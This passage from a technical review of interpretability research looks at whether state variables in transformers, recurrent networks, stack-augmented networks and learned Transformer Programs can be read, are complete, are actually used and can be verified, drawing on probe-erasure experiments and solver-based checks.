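For example, suppose a network stores a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to 0 leaves (0, y). The original probe then always reads 0, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The network fails if its later layers use the first coordinate, even though h still contains y. If they use the second instead, its output stays the same, even though it depends entirely on y.

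Jiang found that a network tracking bracket depth lost close to a third of its accuracy when one direction was deleted, although a new probe could still read the depth as well as before. On parity and permutations, networks lost less than 5 per cent, which would usually suggest that they did not need the variable. The edits to Othello-GPT are less exposed to this criticism because they replaced one reading of the board with another, and the model then produced the moves expected from the new board. A failed edit could still mean that the researcher had changed the wrong copy of the state.

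### Erasing every readable copy

A better test has to remove every copy that a probe can read. Iterative nullspace projection, a method from earlier work that Jiang adapts, does this step by step:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable.
2. Delete the direction that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when new probes do no better than chance, or at a preset limit.

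With h = (y, y), the second deletion leaves (0, 0) and nothing for a third probe to find. The researcher then deletes all the collected directions while the network runs. Deleting many directions can do damage whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted equally many random ones for comparison. The measure is the relative loss:

(normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

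If a network's accuracy on parity falls from 100 to 60 per cent, where chance is 50, the relative loss is 0.8.

On parity and permutations, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions. Jiang repeated the test on two larger pretrained models after further training on parity. The loss was 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. In these tests, variables that had looked irrelevant under single deletions appeared essential.

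The results behind these averages varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Erasure was also incomplete in the pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within the limit of 256 directions, so complete erasure might harm performance more.

I think the parity result shows that the output depends on the readable parity, but not that the network uses this parity to process the next bit. Jiang deleted parity where it first became fully readable, which was at or near the last layer in most of the networks. Only the output stage follows the last layer, and it reads the vector much as a linear probe does, so deleting the answer there is almost bound to hurt performance.

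The bracket task is more informative here because bracket depth could be read from the transformers after the first of their four layers. Deleting 32 directions at that point reduced performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random ones, so later layers do depend on the information in those directions. The comparison is less useful when 100 of the 128 directions are deleted, because even random deletions then reduced performance by 0.59.

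Results from one small Mamba network show a limit of the method. After 23 deletions in the network's last layer, a new linear probe for parity did no better than chance, yet the network lost no accuracy. Since no layers followed, the parity must have survived in some form that a linear probe could not read.

The information a network keeps also depends on what it has to output. Jiang trained some networks to name the type of the innermost open bracket and others to give only the depth, using the same inputs. In the third layer, a probe for the type was 96 per cent accurate on transformers trained to name the type and 54 per cent accurate on those trained to give the depth, where chance was 50 per cent. Giving the depth does not require the type, so a reader inspecting the second group would not find a full list of open brackets. In larger pretrained models, this difference disappeared once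 Jiang compared models with equal accuracy on their tasks.

### Whether a fixed location helps

Recurrent networks seem to offer a simpler target, because a researcher knows where their memory is at every step.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compared recurrent networks and transformers on a counting task. The network receives some number of symbols, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response symbols before it stops. A simple program would count up before the signal and down after it.

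The researchers looked for this counter by searching for a rotation of the hidden vector that puts the count in its own group of coordinates. They copied those coordinates from one run into another. If a run with four responses left receives a count of two, it should stop after two more. The LSTMs and GRUs mostly did what this program would do, though less reliably for large counts. They had learned something close to a counter variable, although their training data contained no numbers.

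Inspecting single neurons was not enough to find the counter. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two rose and fell with the count, so a person looking at the raw activity would probably have picked them out as the counter. Copying those two gave the predicted behaviour in only 40 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent for a learned direction in an LSTM of the same size.

Two-layer transformers solved the task differently. At each step, they went back over the earlier symbols, in effect adding 1 for each symbol before the signal and subtracting 1 for each response. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole vector at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another run. The network did not continue from the new number, which indicates that the vector did not carry the count. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer with too few attention layers cannot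 keep a running state and has to recompute the answer in this way.

A small change to the task, using the same symbol for both halves, also made the recurrent networks harder to interpret. Rotations no longer isolated a clean counter in the GRUs. A more flexible linear map raised the success rate above 95 per cent, but it did so for two different programs, one with a single counter and one with two. The single counter is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can construct it from them. The researchers could control the network without knowing which program described it better. This problem is milder than the one with unrestricted decoders, which can match a network to almost any algorithm.

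Jiang's experiments allow a broader comparison. These are the accuracies of networks trained on sequences of 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 120:

| Network | Parity | Three-object permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.6% |
| Mamba | 77.3% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Transformer | 66.6% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

The LSTMs tracked state best, but linear probes did not find the state in earlier layers of the LSTMs than of the other models. In the third of four layers, the average probe accuracy for parity, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for LSTMs, 0.45 for Mamba and 0.66 for transformers. All three were close to 1 in the last layer. Jiang probed the vectors that pass between layers, not the recurrent memory inside each layer, so these figures do not rule out a more readable state in that memory.

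Mamba is also easy to test incorrectly, because each block returns its output and the running total separately, and only their sum corresponds to a transformer's residual stream after that block. A researcher who reads one quantity and edits the other will get a result that means little, with no warning. Jiang found that the running total alone differed from the sum by 31 per cent in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at either end.

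Researchers had hoped that the fixed location of a recurrent network's state would help more. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three tools made for transformers to two modern recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. The tools mostly worked. For example, probes could recover correct answers from a Mamba model trained to give wrong ones in certain contexts, much as they could from a comparable transformer.

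They also expected the compressed memory to make recurrent models easier to steer, or push towards a chosen behaviour by adding a vector. Steering through the memory worked, but combining it with ordinary steering of the residual stream added only a little. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for a transformer of similar size. The researchers had one more place to intervene because they knew where all the memory was, but they still had to work out what it contained.

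### Why many recurrent designs share the transformer's limits

A state-space model with a fixed memory can still be unable to track some states. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes earlier proofs that place Mamba in the same class of limited-depth computation as ordinary transformers. If the standard conjecture about that class is true, neither design can track five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. The state-space model's linear update makes training fast but also makes the model less powerful. LSTMs and GRUs avoid this limit because their updates are nonlinear, but they must process training sequences one step at a time.

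Whether a linear recurrent network can solve parity depends on which numbers it can multiply its memory by. The invented network at the start of this report reverses the sign of a number whenever it reads a 1. A linear recurrent network that can multiply its memory only by positive numbers cannot do this, and it cannot solve parity for strings of every length. Allowing negative multipliers fixes the problem, and several newer designs do so.

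These designs have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tracking into program traces in which print statements occasionally reveal the state. Linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well, while transformers failed. But the linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones when the trace did not fully show which action had taken place. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports tests of several current designs on sequences four times as long as those in training, and all the designs had low accuracy with five objects.

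### Both designs on the four tests

| Test | Transformers | Recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Fail: a probe has to find the layer as well as the direction | Fail: the location is known, but reading the count takes a learned map |
| Complete | Fail: attention reaches every earlier input | Pass for the whole hidden vector, but not for any variable decoded from it |
| Used | Mixed: later layers use bracket depth, but the removal signal at the box number has no effect | Mostly pass: copied counts change the output as predicted, except in one version of the task |
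| Checkable | Fail: accuracy drops beyond a certain length | Fail so far: perfect scores on longer samples are not a proof |

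## Neural networks with an external memory or stack

An ordinary recurrent network keeps its state in a known place, but reading even a simple count from it requires a trained probe. Other networks have a separate memory, divided into slots, that they must read and write through explicit operations. Anyone can then see which slot the network uses at each step without a probe. How much this explains depends on whether the slots hold the state, because the neural part often has its own memory.

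### Reading and writing by degrees

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a controller to a table of slots, each holding a list of numbers. At each step, the controller takes an input, produces an output and gives instructions for reading and writing the table. A computer would read one slot. The Neural Turing Machine reads a blend of all of them:

r = Σ w(i)M(i)

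M(i) is the content of slot i, and w(i) is the weight on that slot. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the weight is 0.9 on a slot that holds (1, 0) and 0.1 on a slot that holds (0, 1), the controller receives (0.9, 0.1). Blending the slots makes the system trainable. Training improves a network through many small changes to its parameters, so the output has to change smoothly, and it would not if the controller jumped from one slot to another.

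Writing is also a matter of degree. The controller erases part of slot i and then adds new numbers, which changes the slot's content from M(i) to M(i)(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a. Here e sets how much of each coordinate to erase, and a holds the numbers to add. If w(i) and every number in e are 1, a replaces the old content. If w(i) is 0.5 and every number in e is still 1, the slot holds half of the old content plus half of a.

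The controller can find a slot by its content. It produces a key k, and each slot gets a weight proportional to exp(β × similarity), where similarity is 1 if the slot's content matches k perfectly and 0 if the two vectors are unrelated. A larger β puts more of the weight on the closest match. If one of two slots matches k perfectly and the other is unrelated, the match gets 73 per cent of the weight when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 5.

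The controller can also find a slot by its location, for example by shifting its previous weights one slot along. Graves and colleagues give the example of a program that computes x × y. It has to find x whatever its value is, so x needs an address. This comes close to a named variable, except that the slot for x is learned during training rather than declared.

According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), Neural Turing Machines clearly outperformed an LSTM on tasks such as copying and sorting, and the LSTM did not generalise well to longer inputs. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes a successor that also records which memory slots are free and the order in which the controller filled them. After training on random graphs, the Differentiable Neural Computer answered questions about the London Underground, such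 as where a passenger ends up after one stop on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line. Its developers could plot which memory locations the controller read to produce each answer.

### Visible addresses, unlabelled contents

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a Neural Turing Machine to reverse sequences of up to five items, and it also reversed longer ones. Their plots of its read and write positions, averaged over 500 sequences, showed a simple pattern. The network started writing at slot 17 of 20, moved forward one slot per item and wrapped round at the end of the memory. After the end marker, it went through the same slots in reverse order.

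The addresses suggest that each slot holds one item, but they do not prove it, since the contents are unlabelled vectors. To check, Wang and colleagues collected the vectors from one slot at one step across all 500 sequences, labelled each with the item they expected it to hold, and plotted them in two dimensions. Vectors with the same label formed tight clusters. When they deliberately used wrong labels, the labels were mixed together on the plot.

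This is decoding again, so it does not show that the controller uses what the slots contain, but the addresses make it much easier to guess what to decode.

Wang and colleagues also tried sums such as 8 + 6 × 3 − 4, in which the network keeps only the last digit of each intermediate result. Only one network could handle longer sums than it had trained on, and it had a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Their best guess is that this network puts some intermediate results, such as "6 ×", on the stack but keeps five other variables in the controller, including the running total and the latest plus or minus sign. If they are right, a person who decoded the stack perfectly would still miss most of the variables.

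### A stack with half-pushed items

A stack should be easier to follow than a table of slots, because the controller can only push an item onto the top, pop the top item off or read it. To make these operations trainable, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, used a stack on which each item has a strength between 0 and 1. At each step, the stack carries out three operations:

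1. Pop: remove a chosen amount of strength, starting with the top item and continuing downwards.
2. Push: put a new vector on top with a chosen strength.
3. Read: go down from the top until the strengths add up to 1, and return the weighted sum of those items.

Suppose the stack holds A with strength 1 and, above it, B with strength 0.5. A pop of 0.7 removes all of B and 0.2 of A. The controller then pushes C with strength 0.6. The next read gives the controller 0.6C + 0.4A. A person who could recognise A and C separately might not recognise this mixture. The log of operations reads like an ordinary program only if the trained network keeps its strengths close to 0 or 1, which the design does not require.

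### Controllers that prefer their own memory

Hao and colleagues compared two controllers. One was a single linear layer with no memory, so anything it needed later had to go through the stack. The other was an LSTM, which also carries its own vectors from step to step. They trained each combination ten times and tested it on strings roughly twice as long as those in training. These are the median test accuracies:

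| Task | Linear with stack | LSTM with stack | LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string of bits | 100.0% | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| Predict the next closing bracket | 80.3% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Evaluate true-or-false formulas | 91.2% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Choose between "has" and "have" | 68.8% | 88.8% | 88.2% |

The stack made almost no difference to the LSTM. In the reversal task, a network that uses its stack should push while it reads the string and pop while it writes the answer. The LSTM controller instead pushed and popped in the same way throughout, and Hao and colleagues conclude that it relied on its own memory, even though that strategy failed on longer strings.

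When the task required leaving some symbols out of the answer, the linear controller pushed only the symbols needed for the answer, as a programmer would expect. However, training was unreliable, and the worst of the ten runs on ordinary reversal did no better than guessing.

The linear controller had no memory other than the stack, but it did not use the stack as a stack in the bracket task. A sensible program for this task pushes each opening bracket and pops it when the matching bracket closes. The linear controller never popped, but read the top of the stack and pushed a new vector at each step, so the top item acted something like the hidden vector of a recurrent network. A person who took the stack for a list of open brackets would misread it.

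The network did something similar when it had to give the parity of all the bits before the latest one. It was 100 per cent accurate, and the vectors it pushed after reading a 1 took one of two values, depending on the parity. The stack therefore stored the parity, but its depth carried no information.

### Reversal and parity side by side

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) added a stack to a plain recurrent network. They trained it on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 500. The best of ten runs scored 100 per cent on both reversal and parity. Without the stack, the network still scored 100 per cent on parity but only 62 per cent on reversal, where guessing gives 50.

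The logs for the two tasks look quite different. Here is what each network does with the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, with readable symbols in place of the real vectors:

| Bit read | Stack in the reversal task (top first) | Stack in the parity task | Parity in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | empty | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | empty | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | empty | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | empty | 1 |

In the reversal task, the network then pops the items one by one and outputs 1, 1, 0, 1. In the parity task, it never pushes anything. It either leaves the empty stack alone or pops it, which has no effect. The state is in the controller, whose vectors form four clusters, one for each combination of the parity and the latest bit. The invented network at the start of this report has the same four states.

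| Test | Reversal | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Partly: the operations are visible, but each item is a list of eight numbers | Fail: the stack is empty, and reading the controller takes a decoder |
| Complete | Nearly: the controller also has its own vector, but this seems to depend mostly on the latest input | Fail: all the relevant information bypasses the stack |
| Used | Probable pass: the operations match the expected program, and the network fails without a stack | Fail: the network solves the task without the stack |
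| Checkable | Fail: perfect scores on samples of up to 500 symbols are not a proof | Fail, for the same reason |

The reversal result is only a probable pass because Delétang and colleagues observed the stack but did not edit it. Swapping two items on the stack before the first pop should swap the corresponding two bits of the answer.

The network also used its stack in a way a person can follow on a harder task, arithmetic with brackets. It pushed the current result when a bracket opened, left the stack alone while it read numbers and operators, and popped the old result when the bracket closed.

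Another task shows why a log of operations may be visible but hard to read. The network had to sort a string of digits, which only requires counting how often each digit occurs. It mixed pushing with doing nothing within the same step, which let it update one counter while preserving others. It then counted down by mixing popping with doing nothing. No step in this log corresponds to an ordinary stack operation, so the researchers had to infer the counters from the whole pattern. The method was also unreliable, with a best score of 78 per cent.

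### What causes bypass and what prevents it

The parity network, which solves its task without the stack, is a clear case of bypass. Training required only correct answers, and the network's own vector was enough to produce them. Hao and colleagues add that few training examples require a stack. Small improvements to the controller's own memory therefore help immediately, while a stack helps only once the network pushes and pops at the right moments.

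The most direct remedy is a weaker controller, because a controller with no memory cannot store the state internally. But this reduces performance. The linear controller did much worse than the LSTM at choosing between "has" and "have", and it could not compute ordinary parity at all. The bracket task also shows that a weak controller may still store its state on the stack in an unexpected form.

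A milder version of this remedy is to avoid controllers stronger than necessary. Delétang and colleagues found that an LSTM with a stack did about as well in its best runs as a plain recurrent network with a stack, but worse on average. They suspect that an LSTM, which can count in its own memory, does not always settle into a small set of states that work well with a stack.

Designers can also choose tasks that exceed the controller's capacity. A fixed-size vector cannot reliably hold arbitrarily long strings, so training a network to reverse long strings encourages it to use its stack. The training strings have to be long enough for this limit to matter. When Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than ten bits, the networks failed on longer ones, probably because they had in effect memorised the short strings.

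Supervised memory access trains the network on the correct reads and writes as well as the correct answers. This leaves the network much less room to develop its own memory format, but someone has to know the algorithm in advance. Supervision alone also doesn't prevent the controller from writing the correct values to memory while computing its answer from its own hidden state.

### Stacks trained on ordinary text

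For most language tasks, nobody knows the correct stack operations. In *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM with a stack to predict words in Wikipedia text and measured how strongly it pushed after each word. The push strength, which could go up to 4 in this version, was about 0.5 after nouns and usually above 2.5 after verbs, with higher values for verbs that take an object than for other verbs. The network seemed to push more strongly when a word opened a longer phrase.

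The researchers then turned the push strengths into sentence diagrams by splitting each sentence at its strongest pushes. The diagrams scored 31.2 out of 100 for agreement with diagrams based on expert annotation, compared with 13.1 for a rule that always branches to the right. So the visible operations held some information about grammar, although the network hadn't been trained to produce it.

It is less clear that the network needed this information, because the LSTM without a stack predicted words slightly better. In a separate test, networks had to choose a singular or plural verb when other nouns stood between the subject and the verb. With five such nouns, the best stack network was right 78 per cent of the time and the LSTM alone 74 per cent, which suggests that a stack may help with complicated sentences.

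In all these experiments, the researchers interpreted the logs themselves, and they knew the task and the design. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the operation of such stacks is not always interpretable. A direct test of legibility would be to give the logs to people who had not worked on the network and ask them to predict its next output.

### Slots that can be traced to words

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, added memory layers to small language models. Each layer has 262,144 slots, and the model reads eight of them for each token. To find them quickly, it splits its search key into two halves, compares each half with a list of 512 half-keys and combines the best matches. Unlike the model's ordinary weights, the slots keep changing after training, as the model reads new text. A reader can look up where a slot's content came from.

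In one test, the researchers hid five codes, each with a six-digit number, in a passage of about 4,000 tokens and asked the model for one of the numbers. For each digit of the answer, they listed the slots the model read in two memory layers, then displayed the text around the token that had last written to each slot.

In the example, the answer was 964876. For the first digit, 7 of the 16 slots traced back to the right place in the passage. Others traced back to the wrong codes or to unrelated phrases, including one about a bottle of water. The model still gave the correct digit, and most of the slots for the later digits traced back to the right place. Tracing the slots required no probe, because the system can record which token wrote to which slot.

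This tells a reader where a slot's latest update came from, but not everything the slot contains. If only one token uses a slot between updates, the update rule works out as

V ← V + g × s × (v − v̂)

V is the content of the slot, v is the vector to be stored, and v̂ is what the memory returned. s is the slot's share of the reading, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the model relies on the memory. If all eight slots have equal shares and the gate is fully open, each slot moves by only an eighth of the difference between v and v̂. Much of its older content can therefore remain, although the trace shows only the latest token. This may also partly explain why the models often found less than 10 per cent of the numbers after reading the passage once, but more than 50 per cent after reading it twice.

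Several tokens may also write to the same slot, and the system then averages their updates. In one of the models, about 84 per cent of slot uses over 32,000-token stretches of long documents involved a slot that the model used more than once. The vector v is unlabelled and computed from the model's activations at a token, so it may carry information about the context as well as the token.

Information can also travel through the models' recurrent layers and, in some models, through attention. When attention could reach every earlier token, the models learned to set their gates close to zero and ignore the memory. This is the same bypass as in the parity network, but in a much larger system. Zhao and Jones reduced it by limiting attention to the nearest 512 tokens for most of the training, after which the models opened their gates more often.

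Freezing the slots made predictions much worse on long documents and had less effect on short ones, which is good evidence that the memory as a whole matters when the gates are open. It does not show that a particular slot represents what its trace suggests. Testing that would require overwriting the slots that trace back to 964876 with vectors for another number and checking whether the model gives that number instead.

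## Transformer Programs, whose internal variables have names

Transformer Programs, designed by Friedman and colleagues, pass information between layers only through named variables, each with a limited set of values. They have no unlabelled vector, which rules out the bypass seen in networks with a stack. A script converts the trained network into Python code that gives the same outputs, though the code can still be hard to understand.

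### Programs compiled into transformers

The design builds on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Each RASP operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. The operation `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as attention does, and `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions. Other operations change each position separately, as a multilayer perceptron does. To count how often each letter of "abbc" occurs, a RASP program marks the pairs of positions with the same letter and counts the marks for each position, which gives 1, 2, 2, 1.

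*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because people wrote the program, researchers know what the network computes and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. The compiled networks often have more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Later compilers accept richer languages. The compiler in *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), for example, can handle loops.

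With a compiler, someone has to write the program first. Friedman and colleagues wanted training to find it.

### A residual stream made of variables

The simplest example is a network with two layers, each with one attention head, a unit that has its own rule for choosing which positions to read. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in a1b2b2a. The network must output the number that followed the final letter earlier in the input, here 1, or a special symbol if that letter is new.

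At each position, the residual stream starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions`, and each head adds one more. Each variable has ten possible values and its own ten coordinates, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. No component overwrites another's coordinates, so the stream grows from 20 coordinates to 40.

Training chooses which variable a head reads at the current position, which variable it compares this with at other positions, and which variable it copies. It also chooses a matching rule, such as "position 5 matches position 4". The head uses hard attention, which means that it copies from a single position instead of a blend. It takes the nearest match, or the start marker if nothing matches. On a1b2b2a, the learned program produces these values:

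| `positions` | `tokens` | Output of head 1 | Output of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | 1 |

Head 1 copies the previous token. Head 2 takes the current letter, finds the nearest earlier position where head 1 wrote that letter, and copies the token there. For the final a, this is position 2, which holds the answer. In the code, head 1 makes an exception at position 9, where it copies the start marker instead of the token at position 8. This does no harm, because position 9 is the last and no other position reads what head 1 writes there.

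Larger programs also have numerical heads, which add up the values at all matching positions and can therefore count. Lookup tables replace multilayer perceptrons. A small network still computes each table, but it takes only two variables as input, so a script can try every combination of their values and record the results. Two variables with 16 values each give 256 combinations.

The designer of a Transformer Program fixes where each variable is and which values it can take, but training determines what the values mean. In a program that checks two kinds of brackets, for example, one head copies the previous symbol. A lookup table then outputs 13 if the previous and current symbols are "(}" or "{)", and a head in the next layer passes any 13 on to later positions. So 13 means that a bracket has closed with the wrong type, but the variable's name, `mlp_0_0_outputs`, identifies only the component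 that wrote it.

### Choices that harden during training

To make these choices trainable, Friedman and colleagues let each head read a mixture of variables at first, much as a Neural Turing Machine reads a blend of slots. They use a method called Gumbel-Softmax. Each option has a learned score z and some random noise g, and its weight in the mixture is proportional to

exp((z + g) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how evenly the options share the weight. Without the noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get 58 and 42 per cent of the weight when τ is 3. When τ is 0.01, the higher-scoring option gets almost all of it. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then keep only the top-scoring option for each choice.

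The script turns matching rules into `if` statements and writes out the lookup tables. The last component, a classifier, stays numerical. It scores each possible answer by adding up real-valued contributions from all the variables, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary transformers

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of up to 8 symbols, or 16 for tasks involving brackets. On five tasks, including sorting and reversing a string, the best program got more than 99 per cent of output tokens right. The lowest score was 75.69 per cent, for listing the distinct symbols from most to least frequent. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points on the hardest version, which had longer inputs and more symbols.

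Much of this gap seems to come from training. A program with two layers and one head in each can reverse strings perfectly by finding the end of the string, working out the mirror position and copying the symbol from there. But training from random settings on strings of up to 16 symbols produced programs that got only about 24 per cent of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention rules and the lookup table's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9 per cent and the third reached 80.8 per cent.

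The programs compared better with ordinary transformers on language tasks:

| Task | Baseline that ignores word order | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names of people, places and organisations (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Classify questions by type | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Separate subjective from objective sentences | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
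| Classify news by topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. These results are weak evidence about sequential reasoning, because on three of the four classification tasks a method that ignores word order does almost as well. The ordinary transformers were also small models trained for each task.

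For the name-finding task, the program sorts words into groups. One group contains "at", "In" and "Saturday", and another contains "Australia" and "France". An attention head copies the previous word's group, and if that is the group with "at", the score for a place name goes up. This rule is easy to follow, but it is only one of many that contribute to the answer.

### Seven copies of 4

A program can get most tokens right and still rarely give a complete correct answer. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* measures both on the same seven tasks and two versions of addition, one of which adds letters that mark each digit's place. The researchers trained 2,160 models and selected the best for each task. These are some of the results:

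| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram (count each value) | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with place letters | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

For ranking and addition, the token score also counts the filler symbols after a short answer, so part of the score doesn't measure ranks or digits.

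Even the perfect histogram score hid an error. The task is to replace each value with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Given seven copies of 4, the program should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6. In simplified form, the relevant code is:

```
matches = positions where the token is "4"
count   = number of matches              # 7, correct
labels  = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]             # no 7
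answer  = label with the highest score   # 6
```

The program took its labels from the training examples, none of which contained the label 7. Of the 279,936 possible inputs with seven values, only six consist of a single repeated value, so a random sample will usually miss them. With an ordinary transformer, a researcher could have found the wrong answer just as easily but would have needed probes and patching to learn that the count was correct.

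The researchers ran another histogram model of the same size on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it failed on 42. Six of those inputs needed the answer 7, which was missing from the labels. The other 36 contained a value that occurred six times, and the model failed on them even though 6 was among the labels.

The researchers repaired the program by adding training examples with large counts and retraining the whole model from five random starting points. All five models correctly answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values, which proves by exhaustion that they are correct for inputs of those lengths.

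The same approach worked much less well for sorting. Given six 3s, one program returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Only one model sorted all 19,530 possible inputs correctly across six ways of changing the examples and 30 retraining runs. Several of the changes increased the average number of failures.

### A correct count that produces a wrong answer

In frequency ranking, the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 should give 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The program gives 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, one of its heads correctly counts four 4s. The researchers separated this count's contribution to the classifier's scores from everything else:

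| Contribution at the second position | Score for answer 3 | Score for answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer would score highest by a small margin. Each 4 in the input lowers the score for answer 3 by about 2.1 points, but lowers the score for answer 4 by only about 0.4.

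A new program, trained from a different random start on a larger set of examples with more ties, outputs 4, 1, 1. It correctly counts two 3s at the second position, but this count lowers the score for answer 3 by 8.129 and raises the score for answer 1 by 2.142, which again favors a wrong answer. Answer 1 scores less than 0.005 above answer 4, so a tiny change in the weights could have produced a different mistake.

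In both cases, inspection located the error. The heads counted correctly, but the classifier used the count badly. Inspection did not show how the programs rank values in general. Each program has 96 learned heads and lookup tables and more than 2,000 lines of code. The count also feeds into later components, so the −8.584 is only its direct effect, and removing the count from the whole program could change the scores differently.

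The classifier is hard to read even when it gives the right answer. In one of the repaired histogram models, these are the scores for seven copies of 4:

| Contribution | Score for answer 6 | Score for answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of the counts at matching positions, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

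The variable that holds the number 7 weighs against the answer 7. The program is right only because another head adds up the seven counts, and their sum favours 7 strongly enough to outweigh this. Changing the variable from 7 to 6, with all other contributions fixed, would increase the lead of answer 7 from 13.4 to about 15.6 points. A person who relied on the variable's apparent meaning would expect the lead to shrink.

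### The soft model and the extracted program

The Python code describes the network after its choices, such as which variable each head reads, have been made discrete. That network may behave quite differently from the one being trained. One addition model got every answer digit right in 90.50 per cent of cases while its heads could still read mixtures of variables, but the program extracted at the same point in training did so in only 14.16 per cent.

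Suppose a head takes 60 per cent of its input from one variable and 40 per cent from another, and later layers have learned to use both. Extraction keeps only the first variable, so the later layers receive an input they have not learned to handle. Someone who tests the soft model and then reads the extracted code is therefore studying two different systems.

More training gives the later layers time to adapt, but often not enough. The addition model scored 56.12 per cent after its full 500 rounds of training. On double histogram, where the program counts how many values share the same frequency, all five runs scored above 99.89 per cent while soft, but their final programs scored 32.01, 77.28, 92.10, 96.90 and 100 per cent.

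### The cost of checking a program

The researchers used Z3, a constraint solver, to look for errors that samples miss. Z3 searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They translated each program and its task into such conditions and had Z3 search for an input that the program gets wrong. When Z3 found a candidate, they ran the Python code on it to confirm the error. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for every input of the length checked, provided the translation is accurate.

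The selected final programs for six of the nine tasks made errors. For example, the reversal program gave completely correct answers on 99.79 per cent of its test inputs, but it turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The other three programs, for histogram, sorting and double histogram, made no errors on the inputs the researchers checked.

Checking time grows quickly with input length. For the double histogram program, Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs of six values and did not finish within eight hours on inputs of seven. The researchers instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length seven. This is practical only for short inputs, since there are about 2.8 trillion possible inputs of 16 values drawn from six symbols.

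The parity machine avoids this problem because it applies the same four transitions at every step. A Transformer Program has different rules in each layer, and its `positions` variable has a fixed number of values. So although its code is readable, there is no obvious way to extend a proof from short inputs to long ones.

The restricted operations can also make a correct program large. The researchers' handwritten addition program needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers, because carries move from one layer to the next. Their ranking program has only two layers, but its lookup table grows roughly as N to the power V for inputs of length N with V possible values, reaching about 262,000 entries when N = 8 and V = 6. More compact programs may exist.

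### Whether people can read the code

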